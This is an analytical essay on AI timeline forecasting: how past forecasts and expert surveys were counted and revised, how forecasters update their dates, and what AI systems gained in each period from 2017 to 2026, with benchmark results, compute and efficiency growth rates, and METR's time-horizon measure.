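Armstrong first reduced every forecast to one year. He replaced a range with its midpoint, rounded down. If a forecaster gave a year a 50% chance, he used that year, and if the forecast came from a group, he used the median expert's date. If a forecaster had predicted only a slightly weaker AI, or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged. He also had to make judgement calls about phrases such as "within thirty years", which gives fifteen years if read as a range and thirty if read as an end date.

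Armstrong's rule could have added to the cluster he was looking for, because it turns "within forty years" into twenty years if the phrase is read as a range. It also gives very different results from the rule in *2025 in AI predictions*, which puts Sutskever's "five to twenty" years at 2045, while Armstrong's puts it at 2037.

Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). They considered the expert figure weak evidence that experts habitually predict AI at that distance. They found the similarity between the groups more damaging, because it suggested that expertise added nothing. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the idea that people predict AI just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of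 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Two of these findings rested on mistakes, which the research group AI Impacts later explained. Its *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the "expert" label to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, not whether an expert had made it. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

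The other mistake concerns the failed forecasts. Suppose that for thirty years people split evenly between predicting AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. Most of the forecasts that have failed by the end will be ten-year ones, because most of the thirty-year ones won't have come due. Failed forecasts should therefore be shorter on average than the whole set. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that if the two look the same, the later forecasts must differ from the earlier ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded.

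Part of the cluster remained when Armstrong recounted the forecasts by profession. He found that 54% of forecasts from researchers working on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. He called the data "incredibly sparse", and the new window is wider than the old one, so the percentages aren't comparable with the original 34%.

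AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a larger revision of the collection, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results, forecasts that weren't about general AI and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, then added some that were missing, which left 65. It also replaced Armstrong's single year with two dates: the latest at which the speaker implied that AI was still less likely than not, and the earliest at which the speaker implied that it was more likely than not. A forecast such as "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the first date. The median was 2033 for the first date and 2037 for the second, compared with 2030 by Armstrong's method.

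Recording two dates suits "not before" and "by" forecasts better than recording one midpoint. Armstrong's method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably mean much the same thing. The new method also has a weakness, because it records the year 3000 for a person who says that AI will obviously exist before then.

AI Impacts considers the evidence weak that forecasters habitually place AI a fixed number of years away. Forecasts from before and after 2000 do put it at similar distances, but most come from a period of about twenty years, which is too short to show much. Public statements also gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, probably because people with surprising views are keener to announce them. The forecasters may also have been predicting different things. Grace (2015) noted in *Update on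 all the AI predictions* that some meant a near-perfect human replica and others meant software that could undercut a human at work.

More recent forecasts count against the idea that AI predictions always look twenty years ahead. *2025 in AI predictions* reports a significant cluster of forecasts of very large effects by 2030, only five years ahead. But its compiler prefers near-term forecasts because they can be graded sooner, so the collection can't show how common such forecasts are.

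### How survey questions change the date

Surveys are less exposed to people who volunteer exciting views, but their results depend heavily on the wording. AI Impacts has run four large surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Half of the respondents get *fixed-probabilities* questions, which give a probability and ask for the year, and the other half get *fixed-years* questions, which give a year and ask for the probability. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives examples from the first survey, in 2016. One question asked when AI was as likely as not to reach a milestone, and another asked for the chance that it would do so by 2026 or by 2036.

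In 2016, AI researchers gave inconsistent forecasts when asked about the same distribution in two ways. Those asked for the year with a 50% chance of *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) gave a median answer of 40 years away. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%, rather than the 50% that would have matched the first answer.

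An interviewer who asks "When will we have AGI?" may therefore get a more optimistic answer than one who asks "How likely is AGI by 2031?" It isn't clear why. Perhaps people asked for a year imagine how AGI would come about, while those asked for a probability also think of what could prevent it.

The published date does not show this difference. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps require judgement, so another analyst could get a different date from the same answers.

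The newest survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from a Hungarian news site, gives the results alongside the earlier ones:

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues describe its forecast date as 13 years earlier than the one from the 2022 survey, which would make the earlier date 2060. The newest survey has 1,580 respondents, about one in ten of the researchers invited. Its sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which researchers were invited.

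The forecast date depends heavily on which event the survey asks about. In the newest survey, the 50% date was 2042 for HLMI but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. This gap makes little sense if respondents took both definitions literally, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. People can quote the same survey to argue that researchers expect human-level AI fairly soon (2042) or much later (2098).

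### When the date moves

The forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier in eight years. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, once changed even faster: the average predicted wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period. The passage of time accounts for only five years of that drop, so the predicted date itself moved about 40 years earlier.

Other forecasts stay the same number of years away as time passes. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, predicted AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, and he kept repeating that range. It covers 2028 to 2043 if counted from 2023, and 2030 to 2045 if counted from 2025.

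A forecaster can repeat the same range every year without being evasive. Suppose that AGI depends on a discovery that has the same chance of happening each year until it is made. After a year without the discovery, the expected wait is as long as it was before, so the same range is still correct. AI Impacts likewise notes that some reasonable distributions look the same after time has passed.

But assuming a constant yearly chance limits how confident a forecaster can be in a range. If the yearly rate is h, the probability that the event comes between 5 and 20 years from now is e^(−5h) − e^(−20h). This is at most 47%, when the chance is about 9% a year, and the event then has a 37% chance of happening within the first five years. Hinton has given his range a probability of about 50%, just above the limit. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, gave the same range in 2023 with 95% confidence.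 That much confidence is incompatible with a constant chance, so by 2026 his range should have moved to about 2 to 17 years, unless new evidence has changed his mind.

A constant chance also implies that nothing since 2023 has shown whether AGI is getting closer. That is a natural view for people who think AGI needs an unknown breakthrough, but it is much harder to defend for those who expect AGI to come from improving present systems.

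Kokotajlo's dates are easier to examine because the AI Futures Project has published them back to 2018. His median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 in December 2022. It was still 2027 in January 2025, when that date was two years closer. Over the next twelve months, his median moved about three and a half years later, to December 2030. The passing of time can't explain a shift of that size, since the invented distribution's median moved only two years in two years. Kokotajlo gave other reasons, including somewhat slower progress than in *AI 2027* and a new argument based on benchmarks.

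In April 2026, by contrast, AI Futures Project reported that coding by AI agents had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo now estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, he also lowered his estimate of the task length at which AI could automate coding, from three years of human work to one.

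Lifland writes that he has forgotten exactly why his median forecast moved to 2038 in January 2024. He thinks its move to 2035 later that year was at least partly due to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Neither shift looks like an attempt to avoid a test, because both brought the date closer. But the second was partly a response to the people around him, so others shouldn't count it as independent evidence.

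Honest updating is easiest to recognize when a forecaster keeps predicting the same event, explains each change of date when making it, and sometimes moves the date closer. A forecaster who only moves the date later, and mainly when the deadline is near, is probably avoiding a test of the forecast. Changing the definition of AGI along the way makes that more likely.

Judges can compare forecasts more clearly by always asking for the probability by the same year. Kokotajlo put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020, so he had clearly changed his mind. A consistent forecaster's changes should cancel out on average, because someone who already expects to lower the figure to 20% next year has no reason to say 40% now.

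A revised date is a new forecast, whatever the reason for the change, and the old forecast keeps its original check date. Hinton's range from 2023 ends in 2043, no matter how often he has repeated it since.

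## What AI systems gained in each few years since 2017

People typically read "a few years" as three or four. The transformer era contains three periods of about that length: June 2017 to May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3; May 2020 to March 2023, when it released GPT-4; and March 2023 to November 2026. A forecast of "a few years" can be compared with these periods.

### 2017 to 2020: one model for many tasks

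In 2017, a team that wanted to translate text and sort angry reviews from happy ones had to train a separate program for each task, on expensive examples that people had prepared. OpenAI's first GPT (generative pretrained transformer), from June 2018, needed far fewer of these examples because its training had two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learned to predict the next word in several thousand unpublished books. Nobody had to label the books, because the text itself supplied the right answers. In *fine-tuning*, OpenAI trained the same model a little further on labelled examples of one task. The model had 117 million parameters, about half as many as the larger translation model of 2017, so its success didn't come from size.

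Google's BERT followed in October 2018. Google trained it by hiding about 15% of the words in a text and having it predict them from the words on both sides. This made BERT good at classifying text and matching questions to answers, but poor at writing, where only the preceding words are available.

OpenAI continued with next-word prediction. GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could attempt tasks without fine-tuning. For example, adding "TL;DR:" to the end of an article prompted it to write a summary. The summaries were bad and scored barely better on the standard measure than three random sentences from the article.

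In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *scaling laws* that supported building much larger models. They trained many transformers of different sizes and measured the *loss*, which is the model's error in predicting the next word. Loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used in training, so ten times the computation cuts the loss by 11%. That is a small gain for ten times the money, but the trend was so regular that a laboratory could estimate the loss of a huge model before paying to train it. The laws didn't predict which abilities a model with a given loss would have.

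GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, nearly 14,000 times as many as the larger transformer of 2017. A user could put a few solved examples in front of a new problem, and the model would often continue the pattern. In OpenAI's tests, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time but got only 9% of five-digit sums right. OpenAI also asked people to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones, and they were right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

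The best transformer of 2017 translated single sentences, and the best one three years later could attempt almost any task that fits into text, though it was unreliable at many of them. Few people noticed this progress at first. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 essay with later notes, Gwern Branwen recalls that the GPT-3 paper appeared to "no fanfare and much scoffing", because critics saw a colossal expense for moderate gains. Half a year later, the paper had won a best-paper award. An assessment in June 2020 of the previous three years' progress would probably have been too low, which is a reason to assess a period again some time after it ends.

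### 2020 to early 2023: more text, and human feedback

One test, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), covers this whole period. It has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the roughly 90% that the test's designers estimated for experts answering in their own fields.

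Part of the gain came from correcting a mistake in how laboratories divided computation between model size and training text. Training a transformer takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised laboratories to use most of any extra computation to increase N. A laboratory with ten times the computation would build a model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that N and D should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

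DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about the same amount of computation for both, 5.9 × 10²³ operations for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU and Gopher 60%. Chinchilla also needed only a quarter as much computation to run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarizes later research that attributes the earlier mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had tested.

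A model that predicts text well still isn't much of an assistant. Given a question, GPT-3 might continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI's solution was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Reinforcement learning means letting a program try things and adjusting it to do more of what scores well. Here people's preferences supply the score:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the laboratory fine-tunes the model on them.
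2. The model writes several answers to each new prompt, and people rank them.
3. The laboratory trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these rankings.
4. The first model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the laboratory adjusts the first model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

OpenAI reported in 2022 that its testers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

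ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, put a model of this kind behind a free web page. It wasn't a great technical advance, and almost nobody foresaw its consequences. In summer 2022, Gwern had predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, and added that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realized how popular a somewhat improved model with a convenient interface would be. A forecast about what AI can do may therefore be much more or less accurate than one about how many people will use it.

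### 2023 to late 2026: reasoning and agents

GPT-4 began its answer immediately, so it could only write out its working within the answer itself. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used *reasoning model*, which writes a long stretch of working before it replies. OpenAI didn't publish the full method, but the general approach is now well known. The laboratory gives the model problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics or code. The model attempts each problem many times, the program marks the attempts, and the laboratory adjusts the model to make the working that led to correct answers more likely. No person has to rank the attempts, so the process can run on millions of them.

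OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, its ordinary model at the time. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, o1, its successor o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress at OpenAI came entirely from work done after pretraining.

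Companies also turned the models into *agents*. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. This lets it search the web, or run code, read the errors and try again. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel.

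By the autumn of 2026, companies were releasing models almost too fast to follow. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 since January. Many are cheaper or smaller versions of other models, so there were fewer than 44 advances. But OpenAI published only three main GPT models in the whole first period.

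OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, which Axios reported under the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), an independent comparison by Artificial Analysis, ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

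Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a form a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that in another trial, an engineer asked the model to design an operating system. It directed more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced a prototype that starts up on a laptop, with windows, a login screen and drivers for the keyboard and network. Both stories come from the company that sells the model, and they don't show how many other trials failed. Even so, such a trial would have been impossible with GPT-4, which would have lost track of the work within minutes.

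The amount of text a model can handle at once has grown too. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. *Behold Mythos!* gives a limit of 1 million for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. The original form of attention would need almost 240,000 times as many comparisons between tokens at that length, so laboratories have had to find ways to make fewer.

### How long hard benchmarks lasted

Researchers design hard benchmarks so that current models fail them. The time until models pass a benchmark is a fair check on forecasts of "several years" if the test stays the same, but tests often change.

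| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1.96% (October 2023) | about 80% when OpenAI abandoned it (February 2026) | 2 years 4 months | 2,294 problems at first, later a checked set of 500; agents replaced single answers |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) | 1 year 2 months | Spending per puzzle varies between models |
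| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 1 year 2 months | 50 problems at first, 43 after corrections |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) | about 6 months | Two different set-ups for the same model |
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10% (January 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026) | 1 year 10 months | No tools at first, tools later |

*SWE-bench* (2023), by Jimenez and colleagues, took its problems from real faults that users had reported in 12 Python programs. The model had to edit the code so that the program passed its tests. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of the problems, and only the simplest ones. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, after it examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading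 models had been trained on some of the problems. So nobody knows when a model would have passed a sound version of SWE-bench, and a forecast of a 95% score would have been nearly impossible to judge.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of colored-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 52.9% in one version and 54.2% in another, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work*. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. In June 2026, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including the easier tiers. The first and last scores, 5% and 97.6%, are therefore for different sets of problems, but the corrections can't plausibly explain the whole rise.

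ARC-AGI-3 best shows how much a score depends on the test conditions. It puts the player into small games without explaining the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" the test with 99.9%. But EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that ARC Prize, which runs the test, also recorded 62.7% for the same model with its standard *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. The higher score came with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Both results are real, so a forecast of "90% by the end of 2026" that didn't name the harness would be right by one result and wrong by the other.

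Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields, has stayed difficult for longer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 74.2% for the new model with tools such as web search, compared with 65.6% for Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that the published literature contradicts about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers, so the real ceiling is probably below 100%.

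Anyone who said in mid-2025 that AI was several years from solving ARC-AGI-2 or FrontierMath Tier 4 was badly wrong, in any ordinary sense of "several". But it would be a mistake to expect equally fast progress on everything else. Benchmarks need answers that a program can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on such problems. Benchmarks also consist of short, tidy tasks that give the solver everything it needs at the start.

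### What several years did not bring

In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened, and in 2022 Ford stopped funding Argo AI, which was developing its self-driving software. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 and has since expanded to several cities. So driverless taxis arrived at about the promised time, but only in one place and not at the promised scale.

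Gwern predicted in 2022 that even large advances in AI would bring no major progress in self-driving cars over the next two years. This was probably too pessimistic, since Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. But his reasons help explain the earlier misses: the car's own computer can't run the largest models, the companies are tied to old hardware and avoid risk, and driving requires extreme reliability. A car that makes a serious mistake at one junction in a thousand isn't useful, even though a chatbot with the same error rate per answer can be.

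Reliability is still a weakness in late 2026. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and administrative analysis correctly on all five attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt must then be between 62.5% and 91%. It would be 62.5% if the model always got the same questions right and always failed the rest, and 91% (the fifth root of 0.625) if every question were equally hard and the attempts independent. Even at 91%, a user who needs every answer to be right still has to check them all.

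The Remote Labor Index is a better guide to ordinary work than most benchmarks because it uses real freelance projects, such as designs and data analyses, and people judge whether a client would accept the results. When it appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, so the best available model still fails at more than half. The same table lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released ten weeks earlier, so anyone who cites the failure rate in a forecast should include its date.

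Models still don't learn on the job as people do. A new employee improves over months from a few corrections, but laboratories build skills into models one at a time, as Patel notes. He thinks this would be pointless if a human-like learner were close, because such a learner could pick up the skills by itself. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better in recent years at learning from little data, and suspects that laboratories have mostly given them more and better data. Gwern expected in 2022 that continuous learning would come naturally with scale. He later wrote that research supports this but that companies don't yet use it. Patel's argument is a serious reason to expect human-level AI to arrive late, although a laboratory could automate much office work by training one skill after another.

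Robots are also behind. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, where a model controls a two-armed robot, more than double GPT-6 Astra's 29.8%. But the robot is simulated, and Anthropic ran the test itself.

Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition. OpenAI's definition requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, so its announcement of an "AGI era" left open whether Astra meets that definition.

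### How much is owed to the transformer

AI systems have improved since 2017 because of the transformer, but also because laboratories bought far more computation, collected better text and invented new kinds of training. Forecasts depend on how much each contributed. If most of the progress came from the transformer, the next several years could be slow unless somebody makes another such invention, but if most came from spending, progress should continue for as long as laboratories keep spending.

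Gundlach and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for the transformer's advantage. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the leading recurrent design before 2017) and compared the computation each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. The gap widens because the transformer improves faster as computation increases. Suppose that, with C operations of training, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−a) for an LSTM and as C^(−b) for a transformer, with b larger than a. Leaving constants aside, a transformer then needs only C^(a/b) operations to match an LSTM trained with C. The LSTM therefore needs C^(1−a/b) times as much computation, a ratio that grows with C.

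Their curves, extended to the budgets of 2023, show the transformer to be 352 times as efficient as the LSTM. Switching from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's multiplies efficiency by another 3.7, and all the smaller improvements they include multiply it by 2.6. The product is about 3,400 (they give 3,360). Because the factors multiply, their shares are calculated with logarithms, and log 352 is 72% of log 3,360. The transformer therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the efficiency gains that they could explain.

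The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, so a small change in the measured exponents would change it a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and nobody has made the same effort for LSTMs, so better training methods could account for some of the gap. Ho and colleagues earlier estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000 times, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

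Gwern writes that the improvement in the field is "almost entirely due to hardware and making better use of hardware", and that many older papers had the right idea but lacked the data and computation to make it work. In 2022 he went further and suggested that the choice of design hardly matters at a large enough scale, so much simpler networks without attention might do just as well. He conceded in a later note that such networks have remained "distinctly inferior". The weaker claim, that the ideas would have produced little without the hardware, has held up much better.

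The results of Gundlach and colleagues support that weaker claim. They cite an estimate that the computation used in training grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. In powers of ten, computation grew by 7 and efficiency by 3.5, of which the transformer supplied about 2.5. Computation therefore accounts for two thirds of the total and the transformer for about a quarter. Even that quarter depends on how much computation is used in training. For a small model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, all the improvements since 2012 together may have raised efficiency only 20-fold.

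Others think that the contribution of data has been underrated. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined published model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each year, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, while better designs reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, while the 2025 text came from pages across the whole web that a program had picked as most likely to help. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also considers it possible that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, calls the term misleading because it covers whatever progress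 computation doesn't explain.

This doesn't contradict the case for the transformer, because every model in the experiment was a transformer. The experiment was also tiny. Its largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, less than half as many as the larger translation model used in 2017. According to the post, careful selection of text may matter less for large models, and the main value of better designs may have been to keep enormous training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a small experiment can't detect.

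The last candidate is training after pretraining. SemiAnalysis's account of OpenAI states this view most strongly, and the Dwarkesh Podcast post also attributes many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning that the model already produces occasionally. If a thousand attempts at a problem all fail, there is nothing to reinforce. It therefore needed pretrained models that were already fairly good, which came from the transformer, the computation and the text.

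The most plausible explanation for the gains differs by period. Between 2017 and 2020, most of the gains came from the transformer and the money spent on it, and neither would have achieved much alone. By the third period, the transformer can't explain the difference between an early system and a late one, because both were built on it. Reinforcement learning and the computation used for it explain that difference better.

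Gundlach and colleagues warn that measured efficiency gains depend on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern transformers seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size, because only the compute budget has grown. Forecasters who extend the 63% trend should state that they are assuming compute budgets will keep growing.

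## How fast progress has been, and what that implies for the next several years

Readers can use a published growth rate to convert "several years" into an amount of progress. The many published rates for AI differ so much that two people can agree on the period and still expect very different results. The rates differ partly because they measure different things. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency describe what goes into a model, while the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon describe how well it does on tests.

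### Computation and efficiency

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, grew about ten-million-fold from 2012 to 2023, an average of about 4.3-fold a year. Epoch AI has estimated four- to fivefold annual growth for leading models. At 4.3-fold a year, compute grows about 80-fold in three years and nearly 1,500-fold in five.

Companies now keep most details of their training runs secret, so outsiders have to infer how much compute they used. Compute estimates can also leave out important changes. If o1, o3 and GPT-5 were built on the same pretrained model, an estimate of pretraining compute would have shown no growth between them.

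Algorithmic efficiency is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 works out to 2.5 times a year. The part of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain is about 2.2 times a year for the largest models. Most of the gain appears only at large scale, so the figure for very small models is perhaps 1.3 times a year. In December 2025 Epoch AI published a much higher estimate of about six times a year. Its researchers worked out how much the best models had improved, subtracted the part that extra compute would explain, and credited the rest to better software. That remainder includes the effects of better text and any training aimed at the benchmarks themselves, as well as errors in the compute estimates.

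Multiplying the two rates gives the growth in *effective compute*, which is about 11-fold a year with the older efficiency estimate and 26-fold with the newer one. Over three years, that compounds to about 1,200-fold and 17,000-fold. By Kaplan's scaling law, the first would cut a model's prediction error by about 30% and the second by about 39%. Forecasters can therefore disagree widely about inputs but only modestly about the resulting error. Nobody knows how a 39% lower error would affect jobs or discoveries.

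### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI gives every model an ability score and every benchmark a difficulty score, then adjusts both until the predicted results match the real ones as closely as possible. Readers can then compare an old model with a new one even if the two share no benchmarks, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks.

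Epoch AI scores model capabilities on an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Its latest analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. The highest score in that data is 162.5, for Claude Fable 5. At the same rate, three more years would add 42 points, about twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and five years would add 70.

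Even a short projection of the index is uncertain. For 1 January 2027, the trend gives a score of 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. That ten-point range equals almost nine months of progress, although the projection extends less than seven months beyond the last model in the fit. The index also measures only what its benchmarks test, and no existing benchmark could distinguish a score of 200 from one of 230.

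### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure in March 2025 with more natural units. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays people to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an estimate.
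2. The model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve to the results: p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes much faster than a person, and its chance of success varies from task to task. METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

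| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from Time Horizon 1.1, the enlarged set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) released in January. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the interval for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

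METR calculates a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. It rounds the first of these to seven months. Kokotajlo adopted a fourth commonly used figure, four months, in April 2026.

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The old method penalized steep curves, and the flatter curves that resulted raised the 50% horizons of strong models. A 20% fall is only a third of a doubling, and there were about six and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, so a fall that large would lengthen the doubling time by about 5%, from 131 days to about 138.

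The choice of tasks matters more. Without the tasks METR had made public, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public problems about speeding up AI code. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them. Other reasonable ways of drawing the curve also lower recent time horizons, by up to 35%.

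The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates within a factor of four. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times. *Against the METR graph*, an essay on the news site Transformer, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

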